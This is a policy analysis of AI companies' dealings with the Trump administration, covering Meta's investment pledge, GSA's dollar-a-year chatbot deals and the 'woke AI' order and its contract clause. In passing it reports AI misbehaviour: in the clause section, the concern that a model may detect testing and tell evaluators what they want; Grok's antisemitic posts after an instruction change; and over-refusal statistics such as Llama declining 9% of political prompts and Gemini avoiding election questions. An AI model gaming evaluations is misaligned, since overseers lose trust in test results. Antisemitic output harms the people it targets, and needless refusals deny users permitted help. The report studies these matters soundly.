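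*Notes and thoughts on Meta and Microsoft discussion at GS Communicopia*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, then estimated how the $600 billion might break down. It put Meta's worldwide running costs for the four years at $450 billion to $500 billion, excluding depreciation to avoid counting the same servers twice. If three quarters of that went to American operations, it would account for about $350 billion of the pledge. The remaining $250 billion would be capital spending in the United States, or a little over $60 billion a year.

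Meta was already planning to spend more than $60 billion worldwide in 2025. The newsletter's three-quarters figure for the American share of running costs is a guess, but the result does not depend much on it. If the share were only 60 percent, Meta would need about $79 billion of US capital spending a year, still well below the $99 billion it had implied for 2026. Unless Meta was building a large share of its data centres abroad, it could keep its promise to the president by carrying out the plans it had already described to shareholders.

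Since then it has spent more than those plans. The table sets out the company's successive figures for capital spending worldwide.

| Date of Meta's figure | Capital spending in 2025 | Capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, before the dinner | $66–72 billion forecast | about $99 billion implied |
| January 2026 | $72.2 billion actual | $115–135 billion forecast |
| July 2026 | | $130–145 billion forecast |
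| October 2026 | | $135–145 billion forecast |

The January figures come from Meta (2026) and the July forecast from Meta (2026). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the October forecast and reports spending of $31 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $34.9 billion in the third. If Meta's 2026 spending falls at the middle of the latest range, the company will have spent about $212 billion over 2025 and 2026, compared with the $168 billion implied by its guidance before the dinner. The pledge could have added at most the extra $44 billion so far.

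Meta's investment pledge probably accounts for little or none of the growth in its spending. Gerut quotes an S&P Global estimate that capital spending on technology infrastructure across the industry will almost double, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. Meta's own spending will also almost double, so its growth matches the industry's and needs no special explanation. In January, Meta attributed the growth to its AI lab and its core business.

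Zuckerberg had given a commercial reason within weeks of the dinner. He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly and missing the arrival of superintelligence would be worse (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). In the same interview, he said he wanted to stay out of partisan politics and that this administration was keener than others to help build infrastructure.

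Some of the money is tied to a specific project. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes a 5-gigawatt campus in Richland Parish that will support 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones. Meta first announced the site, at $10 billion, in December 2024, after Trump's election but before he took office. But the company gave few specifics when it formally confirmed the $600 billion pledge in November 2025, as Engadget's *Meta says it will invest $600 billion in the US* noted.

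### Why a pledge is useful to both sides

An investment pledge can work as a political exchange. On the day a company makes it, the president gets a large number, a chief executive to announce it on camera, and credit for jobs that may not exist for years. The company gives up very little if it was going to spend the money anyway, and it gains some goodwill with officials who control permits, tariffs and export licences.

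Trump's tariff offer strengthened the incentive. The exemption also covered companies that were "planning" to build, so an announcement could save a company money before any construction began. Companies would also have had a reason to announce the largest figure they could defend, including payroll and purchases from suppliers if those raised the total.

Such a pledge is hard to enforce. The companies signed no contract with the government at the dinner, and no agency defined "investment" or required progress reports. Meta's pledge runs to the end of 2028, three weeks before Trump's term ends, so he will benefit from it until almost the end of his presidency before anyone can say whether Meta kept it. Trump could still enforce a pledge informally by withholding a permit or an exemption from a company that embarrassed him, which might worry the company more than a breach of contract would.

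An earlier investment pledge made at the White House failed. In July 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced there that it would spend $10 billion on a factory in Wisconsin and create 13,000 jobs. By 2021 it had cut the plan to $672 million and 1,454 jobs. Wisconsin had tied its subsidies to a contract, so it could reduce them when Foxconn scaled back. The federal government had no comparable contract with the guests at Trump's dinner.

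The companies can credibly say that their numbers reflected real plans and were not just for show. Li, Meta's finance chief, called the $600 billion the "best line of sight" the company had on its future US spending. A listed company risks lawsuits if it misleads investors about such a plan, so a finance chief has reason to be careful even when the chief executive is improvising. Meta has also spent more than it forecast. On this evidence, the AI companies' pledges were much more reliable than Foxconn's.

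But an accurate pledge can still be a political favour. Meta needed to tell its shareholders about its spending, but it did not need to do so at a dinner with Trump or ask him which number he preferred. Competition between AI companies best explains the spending, and the wish to please Trump best explains when and where they announced it. This limits what critics can infer from the size of the sums, because a company that would have spent $600 billion under any president has shown only that it was willing to let Trump take credit.

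### Schools, data centres and electricity bills

The companies made smaller promises in the same way. In the summer of 2025, more than 60 companies and organizations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to provide AI tools, training or funding for schools over four years. Melania Trump hosted a White House meeting on AI education a few hours before the dinner. Pichai announced $1 billion for education and job training, including $150 million in AI grants, according to Smith, although Google had already made the $1 billion public in August. Giving AI products to students also helps companies find future customers, so they had a commercial reason to make this pledge, too, without a president's involvement.

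In November 2025, a month after a public quarrel with David Sacks, Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres with the cloud company Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. It made the announcement in a press release rather than at the White House, but linked the project to the goals of Trump's AI action plan. Anthropic was short of computing power and needed the data centres regardless of Sacks's opinion of it. It had accommodated the administration less than the other frontier AI companies had, and citing the action plan was a small accommodation that required it to give up nothing.

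By 2026 data centres had become a political liability because many voters blamed them for rising electricity bills. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a "ratepayer protection pledge" at the White House. They promised to supply or pay for the power their data centres need, and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades, so that households would not bear these costs. The pledge was more demanding than the earlier ones, which covered spending the companies had already chosen. It was voluntary, but state regulators, who set most electricity rates, could write its terms into binding tariffs. Some signatories had made similar promises before Trump asked.

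OpenAI kept making commitments after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 shifted power in Congress. Two days after the vote, Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026) reported new data-centre promises and policy recommendations from the company. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, then said that it would press ahead with building despite the shift, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). If OpenAI had been building mainly to please Trump's party, it would have had a reason to hesitate that week.

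## Government access to chatbots for a dollar or less

In August 2025 AI companies began offering chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar or less. The offers came through OneGov, a programme that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, had started that April. Agencies had long bought the same software separately, often at different prices. Trump ordered them in March 2025 to consolidate their purchasing, and OneGov lets GSA negotiate one set of prices for all of them. Most OneGov agreements offer much smaller, ordinary bulk discounts on products such as Adobe's document software.

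### The agreements

GSA announced the first offer, from OpenAI, on 6 August 2025, two weeks after the AI action plan came out. Any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1, along with training and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. GSA encouraged other American AI companies to follow. Anthropic made the same offer six days later and opened it to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch, according to GSA. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported that Google then undercut both at 47 cents. xAI and the search company Perplexity charged even less.

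| Product | Announced | Original price per agency | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 6 August 2025 | $1 for a year | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 August 2025 | $1 for up to a year | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | August 2025 | $0.47 for a year | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | September 2025 | $0.42 for 18 months | $0.42 until March 2027 |
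| Perplexity | November 2025 | $0.25 | $0.25 until March 2027 |

The last column comes from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list whose title reflects the agency's new name for AI, "super intelligence". Microsoft included a free year of its Copilot assistant in a larger package of discounts, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*. The same page listed ChatGPT at $1 per user in May 2026, although the original announcement had said $1 per agency. A department with 50,000 employees would pay $50,000 at the per-user price and $1 at the per-agency price, both tiny sums for enterprise software.

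GSA credited Trump's AI action plan in all three of its announcements of the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI deals, but the executives' own statements are better evidence of what the companies wanted to convey. Altman said OpenAI was "delivering on President Trump's AI Action Plan". Musk thanked Trump for making xAI's models available to every agency, according to Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI*. Amodei spoke of America's AI leadership and competitive advantage, and mentioned neither Trump nor the plan. FedScoop reported that GSA officials also linked their approval of the companies' products to the administration's campaign against "ideological bias" in AI.

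### How a nominal price can become expensive

A nominal price removes the main obstacle to adopting new software, the need to justify the expense. Leaving becomes harder as employees save projects in the chatbot, learn how it behaves and build it into their routines, and the agency may also connect it to its own records. The vendor can then charge up to a rival's price plus the cost of the disruption and retraining that switching would involve before leaving becomes worthwhile. The agency had the most bargaining power before it adopted the product, when the one-dollar price seemed to leave little to negotiate.

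Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University Law School, made this argument in a March 2026 paper. She compared the deals to loss leaders, products that a shop sells below cost to bring in customers. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* quotes her warning, "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." She expects habit, rather than technical constraints, to keep agencies with one product, because most people would rather stay with a tool than move their work. Her remedies include agreeing on a binding price for after the promotion and publishing the renewal terms.

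Few renewal terms were public. Carahsoft, the reseller that handled several of the deals, said that Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price and that OpenAI's price would depend on the number of users. Its page for Claude listed no renewal terms. Early in 2026, OpenAI's head of government sales declined to estimate future prices, citing competition, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. Mike Horton, who was acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation until November 2025, told FedScoop that the companies wanted agencies to build their work around a product so that they could not afford to remove it when the price rose.

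GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in, saying agencies remain free to choose other products. The Department of Health and Human Services, the first agency to take up OpenAI's offer, lends this some support because its staff could also use Claude. An agency that already runs two chatbots can move work between them fairly easily, which limits what either vendor can charge. Nominal prices made it easier for agencies to try several products at once, so they may have reduced dependence on any one company while increasing dependence on chatbots in general.

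### The rule on buying-in and the Ask Sage protest

Federal purchasing rules call a similar practice "buying-in". The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* describes it as offering a price below anticipated cost while expecting to recover the loss later, either by increasing the contract amount after award or through follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices". The regulation's *3.501 Buying-in* warns that the practice may reduce competition or lead to poor performance, and requires the contracting officer to stop the vendor from recovering its losses. *Buying-in is Risky but Not Prohibited by FAR* (2015) explains that the regulation does not forbid the low offer itself.

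The AI deals fit the first half of this definition, because running a chatbot for a whole department costs far more than a dollar. The second half is harder to establish, because it depends on what the vendor expected and on whether the later price is artificially high or the normal commercial one. The rule also works best where officials examine a supplier's costs, as they might for a new aircraft. With commercial software they usually compare market prices, so they would have trouble telling whether a renewal price was set to recover the previous year's losses.

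Only one company is known to have challenged the deals formally. Ask Sage, a small business that gives agencies access to various AI models, filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements on 15 August 2025 and soon added one against Google's. It alleged that the deals failed federal security requirements, broke pricing rules, avoided competition and would lead to lock-in. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, complained of one-year deals with "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five", according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Ask Sage had an obvious commercial interest in the protests, since it would struggle to match a price of $1 or less.

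The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts, dismissed the protest over ChatGPT on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether the price was lawful. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA had not awarded a new contract. Carahsoft had sold ChatGPT to the government since June 2024 under an existing contract, and GSA had amended its price list. GAO does not normally review such amendments. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only an actual or prospective bidder may raise that objection, which excludes suppliers to the contractor such as Ask Sage. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reports that GAO dismissed the protest over Claude the same day, so the buying-in question remains untested.

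### The end of the dollar deals

On 27 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump told all agencies to stop using the company's products. The same day, a GSA official said Anthropic's OneGov deal was over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). GSA also removed Claude from its main catalogue of approved products and from USAi, a platform where agencies test AI models. A federal court paused Trump's order on 26 March, and about a week later GSA restored Anthropic to its previous position.

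As of August 2026, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deals were all due to expire on 30 September. OpenAI's replacement deal, which GSA announced on 10 September, lasts 27 months. Agencies now pay half the normal price for the tokens they use (the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure usage). There is no minimum order, and state, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. OpenAI also waived a monthly licence fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA's web page, lists further protections for the government: OpenAI must provide data on usage and savings, and GSA gets most-favoured pricing and a review after one year.

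Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026). On 27 October, while still fighting the Pentagon in court, it agreed to a 40 percent discount on usage, also with no minimum. Google has kept its price at 47 cents and extended the offer twice, most recently until 28 February 2027 (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026).

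The change is large for agencies that use these products heavily. Suppose an agency's ChatGPT use would cost $2 million a year at the normal price. The agency paid $1 under the old deal and pays $1 million under the new one. It also takes on the risk that its usage will grow. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites the research firm Gartner's view that vendors do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens, which makes costs hard to predict. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits.

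The critics were therefore right that the prices would rise, but GSA officials had called the offers temporary, and the federal chief information officer predicted in December 2025 that renewals would cost more than $1. The new prices are also well below what the companies charge other customers, which seems inconsistent with the "artificially high" prices in the buying-in rule. Competition probably helped keep them down, since an agency unhappy with OpenAI's new terms could still get Gemini for 47 cents. A stricter test will come in 2028 and 2029, when the discounts end and agencies will have used the products for more than three years.

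### Counting the savings

GSA claimed that OneGov saved $1.1 billion in its first year (*OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*), and the claimed total had reached about $1.68 billion by September 2026. The AI deals account for $1.4 billion of that total, and GSA says they gave about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools.

GSA does not explain in its announcements how it reached these totals. Its catalogue lists most discounts as percentages off the list price. The usual way to calculate savings is to multiply the list price by the number of licences and subtract what agencies paid, so when the price is a dollar, nearly the whole list price counts as a saving. The AI figure works out at $400 per employee with access. OpenAI's $15 monthly fee comes to $180 a year, so GSA must have used higher list prices, counted several products per person, or both.

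The main problem is that this method assumes agencies would otherwise have paid full price for everyone. Many would have bought licences for a few teams, or waited. Having access also doesn't mean that employees use the product. OpenAI counted just over a million government users of ChatGPT in 2026, including state and local employees. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA who defends the programme, told FedScoop that a deal should be judged by whether the buyer needs the product and would have been willing to pay more. By her standard, GSA would need to know what agencies had been willing to pay, and the real saving is probably well below $1.4 billion.

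The claimed total could also be too low in one respect. It leaves out discounts that some agencies have negotiated elsewhere using OneGov prices, according to Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's office for IT products (Government Executive, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*, 2026). But neither figure subtracts the cost of connecting the software to agency systems, training staff, or switching later.

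Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates the savings from its 40 percent discount at $1 billion. Savings from a percentage discount grow with spending. If the estimate is measured against the normal price, governments would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion to save that much.

### Loss-leaders or political gestures

That estimate largely explains why a company would give its product away for a year. Anthropic says that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in the year to October 2026, despite the weeks when Trump's order was in force. In *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government*, Shadid compares the dollar deals to the way Palantir and SpaceX won small government contracts first and then expanded.

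Technology companies also made such offers to the government under Biden. After a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft offered agencies a free security upgrade. ProPublica found that switching to a competitor after the trial would have cost so much that customers had little choice but to pay the higher fees. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan "was successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only aim was to answer an urgent request from the administration, which could be true even though the offer also won it customers.

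The best evidence that the 2025 deals were mainly commercial is that companies with very different relationships to Trump took part. OpenAI's leaders were courting him, xAI's Elon Musk had recently quarrelled with him, and Anthropic was at odds with his administration over regulation, yet all three companies made nearly the same offer within two months. Each new entrant matched or undercut the last, as companies do when they fear losing a market to rivals.

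Politics still affected the timing and presentation of these deals. OpenAI had sold ChatGPT to agencies for more than a year before it cut the price to a dollar. The cut came just after the White House published a plan that called for faster adoption of AI, and it gave the administration an early success to announce. Altman praised the plan again when OpenAI renewed in 2026, while Anthropic's announcement of its own renewal did not mention it. The two companies still ended up with similar contracts. The low price did not protect Anthropic when it quarrelled with the Pentagon, and GSA dropped Claude on the day Trump gave the order.

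## The 2025 order against "woke AI" and how companies answered it

On 23 July 2025, two weeks before the first deal to sell agencies a chatbot for a dollar, Trump signed an order that set political neutrality conditions for the language models agencies buy. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order was more limited than that remark suggests, and by October 2026 officials had dropped most of its language from the contract clause meant to carry it out.

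### What the order requires

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

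The order bans developers from "intentionally" encoding judgments, so it does not seem to cover a political slant that a model picks up unintentionally from the text it learns from. The exception for judgments that users can find out about makes the ban partly a disclosure rule. Vendors can satisfy it by publishing a model's specifications, its test results or its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before a conversation starts. The order tells officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

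If a vendor loses its contract because it broke these terms and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, it must pay to take the system out of service. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. It applies only to federal purchases, and its opening section says the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models sold privately.

That section also lists three failures by unnamed models. One of the models is recognizably Google's Gemini, which drew racially diverse Vikings and Founding Fathers in February 2024. Google suspended the feature within days, and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. The company had therefore responded to the order's best-known example 17 months before Trump signed it.

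### From guidance to a contract clause

The White House budget director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance three weeks late, on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) kept both principles but left out the reference to DEI. Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report biased answers. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

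A vendor must supply at least its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model such as a "system card", materials to help users, and a way for users to send complaints. Large AI companies already published most of this. An agency that wants more can ask about training, content filters, system prompts and changes made to comply with foreign regulation. It can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and Vought's example is a test that uses pairs of political prompts. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Those contracts included the dollar deals that GSA signed in 2025, before the guidance came out.

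Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where they could. Defense Secretary Hegseth later complained of "woke AI", and David Sacks used the word against Anthropic. They were mostly objecting to limits on military use and to the company's views on regulation, neither of which the order addresses.

Agencies then had to turn the principles into contract terms. The Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its purchasing staff in May. GSA's version mattered more because it would apply to contracts used across the government. GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026 and a fuller one, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. The March draft was stricter than the order in two ways. It banned intentional ideological judgments even if users could find out about them, which the order had allowed, and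 it let GSA test a model with benchmarks that the vendor had no right to see.

After industry objected, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the new text dropped DEI and required that a vendor get written notice and a chance to fix problems before becoming liable. But the draft was more specific about how a vendor might break the rule. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) points out that it covered the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. So a contractor that only configured another company's model could be at fault.

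GSA heard objections in person on 14 July, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the session. Speakers complained that the principles came with no objective benchmarks, standard metrics or clear evaluation procedure. They said contractors would have to assess commercial models they had not built, and could face suspension or heavy costs after failing a secret test. Some also raised concerns about free expression. Another objection was that a model may detect that it is being tested and give the answers the evaluator wants, so good results might not predict how it responds to ordinary users. Suggested remedies included tying the clause to established standards and requiring only commercially reasonable efforts.

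More than 75 written comments followed. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and that a contractors' coalition said its members could not generally "guarantee model neutrality". At the end of September, GSA issued the clause with most of the neutrality language removed, effective 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", a policy that applies while formal rulemaking continues (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

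| Text | What it asks of the model | What the vendor risks |
|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | Truthfulness and neutrality; names DEI as a dogma | Costs of removal, after a chance to fix the problem |
| Guidance, December 2025 | The same two principles, without naming DEI | Termination if it refuses to correct a breach |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Names DEI again; no exception for disclosed judgments | Costs of removal, with no cap and no period to fix the problem |
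| GSA draft, June 2026 | Drops DEI; bans embedding ideology through training or configuration | Capped costs, after written notice |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity | Costs up to 25 percent of the order; suspension at any time |

The cap on costs makes the penalty almost meaningless for a nominal-price deal. If GSA added the clause to Google's 47-cent agreement, the cap, a quarter of an agency's order, would be about 12 cents. Losing federal customers would be a much greater threat to vendors.

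Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about the dollar deals, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" (quoted in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. But GSA can still ask for documents on how a vendor tests for compliance with the principles and check models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause does not define. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the clause left an official "a little bit of room" to force a vendor to act, though much less than earlier drafts.

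### The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Before the guidance came out, companies had no official way to show that their models were neutral, as Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) pointed out. OpenAI and Anthropic each published its own test that autumn.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published on 9 October 2025, describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in either direction. Another copy of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

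The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for political bias than their predecessors. Among the older models, o3 did worst at 0.138, and GPT-4o scored 0.107. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, and strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed political bias, partly because most people ask about other things. ChatGPT was handling around 2.5 billion prompts a day that summer, so 0.01 percent would be 250,000 answers a day.

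OpenAI tested only its own models, while Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published on 13 November 2025, also covered rivals' models. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair asking for similar work from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, mainly on whether each model had helped both sides with equal depth, engagement and evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness score | Tested with its system prompt? |
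|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic described the top four as about equal. On a second measure, how often an answer acknowledged the other side, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 scored 46 percent and its Sonnet 4.5 scored 35 percent, compared with 34 percent for Grok and 31 percent for Llama. Llama refused most often, 9 percent of the time, while Grok almost never refused.

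Anthropic had a conflict of interest in using Claude to grade its rivals. As a check, it had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. The different setups are a more serious problem. Claude ran with a system prompt that Anthropic had recently updated to ask for even-handedness, while GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that these prompts can noticeably change the result. GPT-5's gap of five or six points behind Claude is therefore weak evidence about the version of ChatGPT that people use. Llama's gap is much larger and probably reflects a real difference in even-handedness.

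### What a pair of prompts can and cannot reveal

A tester might ask a model for two persuasive essays, one arguing that immigration raises crime in the United States and the other that it does not. If the model wrote a few thin bullet points for the first and three detailed paragraphs for the second, Anthropic's grader would give it a low score. A model that wrote two essays of equal length, with equally strong evidence, would get a high score. The method is good at catching uneven treatment, which a single prompt would not reveal because either essay might look reasonable by itself.

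But most American research finds that immigrants are no more likely to be imprisoned than people born in the US. To make the essays equally convincing, the second model would have to exaggerate the evidence for one side or omit evidence for the other. The order's two principles conflict here because the more neutral pair of essays is less truthful. The first model's lopsided essays might simply reflect the research. The grader compares the two answers with each other, so a model that invented the same number of statistics for both could still score well.

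This kind of test also misses slant in answers to neutral questions, and Anthropic's covers only single replies, mostly on American politics. OpenAI's test addresses the first problem by including neutral questions. Its five questions on border policy range from a complaint about "racist border militarization" to a claim that the country is being invaded, with a neutral question about the border's role in between. A good model should rely on the same facts for all five. OpenAI also penalizes one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so a model can state settled facts without presenting another side. But OpenAI itself decided which viewpoints were legitimate, since it wrote the model answers it used to develop the grading rules.

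### Meta, xAI, Google and Microsoft

Meta had agreed with the administration's complaint before the order was issued. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet. It said Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on these topics, down from 7 percent for the previous version, and showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok. Anthropic's later results look quite different, but the two companies used different questions.

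In August 2025, about two weeks after Trump signed the order, Meta took on Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The appointment was part of the settlement of a lawsuit Starbuck had filed in April, after Meta's chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the attack on the Capitol. The lawsuit was a reason for the appointment independent of the order, but a company could have settled a defamation claim with money alone, and choosing a prominent conservative to advise on bias was also a political gesture.

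xAI hardly had to change its message. Musk had complained about "woke" chatbots since 2022 and marketed Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", which is close to the name of the order's first principle. In early July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks, and xAI apologized and removed the instruction. That August, Public Citizen and other groups urged the budget office to keep Grok out of the government, partly because it failed the order's own standard. GSA announced its deal with xAI the next month. An instruction of that kind looks very much like an intentional judgment about politics, so the episode was an early sign that officials would not enforce the order strictly against every vendor.

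Google and Microsoft were much quieter. Since 2024, Google's Gemini app had declined to answer many questions about elections and political figures, which avoids some accusations of bias. Microsoft, along with Nvidia and Palantir, objected in writing to GSA's June draft. Microsoft was particularly concerned about responsibility for open models built by others, and it declined to comment to Will on the final version. Google and Microsoft both sell a lot to the government and had little to gain from a public argument about "woke" AI.

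### Whether the models moved

Independent researchers had found a leftward slant in AI models before the order. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, often including Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on most of the questions. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, so a vendor could probably make a federal version of its chatbot more neutral without retraining it.

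Before the order, some models were also moving to the right. Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *Turning right?*, repeatedly gave successive versions of ChatGPT a standard political questionnaire. The answers stayed on the libertarian left but shifted significantly to the right between versions, all of which were released before Trump returned to office. The New York Times' *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) tracked Grok's answers to 41 political questions. By 11 July 2025, 12 days before the order, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left. Musk had publicly promised changes.

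The release dates also make it hard to credit the order with the results that companies published that autumn. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the top scorers in Anthropic's test, came out before the order. GPT-5 came out 15 days after it, too soon for OpenAI to have retrained the model in response. OpenAI's first public rules for model behaviour, in May 2024, already asked for an objective point of view. Anthropic has trained Claude on traits such as avoiding partisan stances since early 2024, and has reported political bias results for its models since February 2025.

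The administration may still have had some influence before July 2025. Vance had demanded AI free of ideological bias in February, two months before Meta's statement about Llama, and companies may have prepared for what they expected. The order also probably affected what companies published. Anthropic released its comparison with rivals a month after Sacks attacked the company, and a vendor that expects agencies to ask for bias results has a reason to prepare some. The order's clearest effects are on contracts and paperwork. To find out whether it changed the models, researchers would need to put the same questions to versions released before and after the December guidance. The studies by Westwood, Liu and their colleagues are too early to make that comparison.

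### The government as buyer and the pressure on speech

The administration's legal argument is that a buyer may decide what to buy. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer citizens' questions has good reason to want it to be nonpartisan, as it expects its employees to be nonpartisan at work. The Supreme Court has long allowed the government to set terms for programmes it pays for, notably in Rust v. Sullivan (1991). Brookings notes that the Biden administration also set conditions for the government's own use of AI, with an emphasis on preventing discrimination.

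Critics respond that the conditions affect what companies say to everyone else. In a 2013 case about AIDS funding, the Supreme Court held that the government may not use its money to control a recipient's speech outside the programme it funds. A system prompt for federal users stays within the programme, but training can reach beyond it because a company usually sells the same underlying model to the public. GSA's final clause still calls for reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model for objectivity, so it could also affect private users. A company could avoid this by building a separate model for the government, but that would be expensive.

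The vague terms add to the problem. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "unsolicited ideological content" could be code for the government deciding that certain content is ideological and refusing to work with the company that produces it. A vendor that does not know what is prohibited may avoid anything an official could dislike. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the government generally may not end a contract to punish a contractor's speech on public matters. But proving that motive would be hard when the test is secret, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI.

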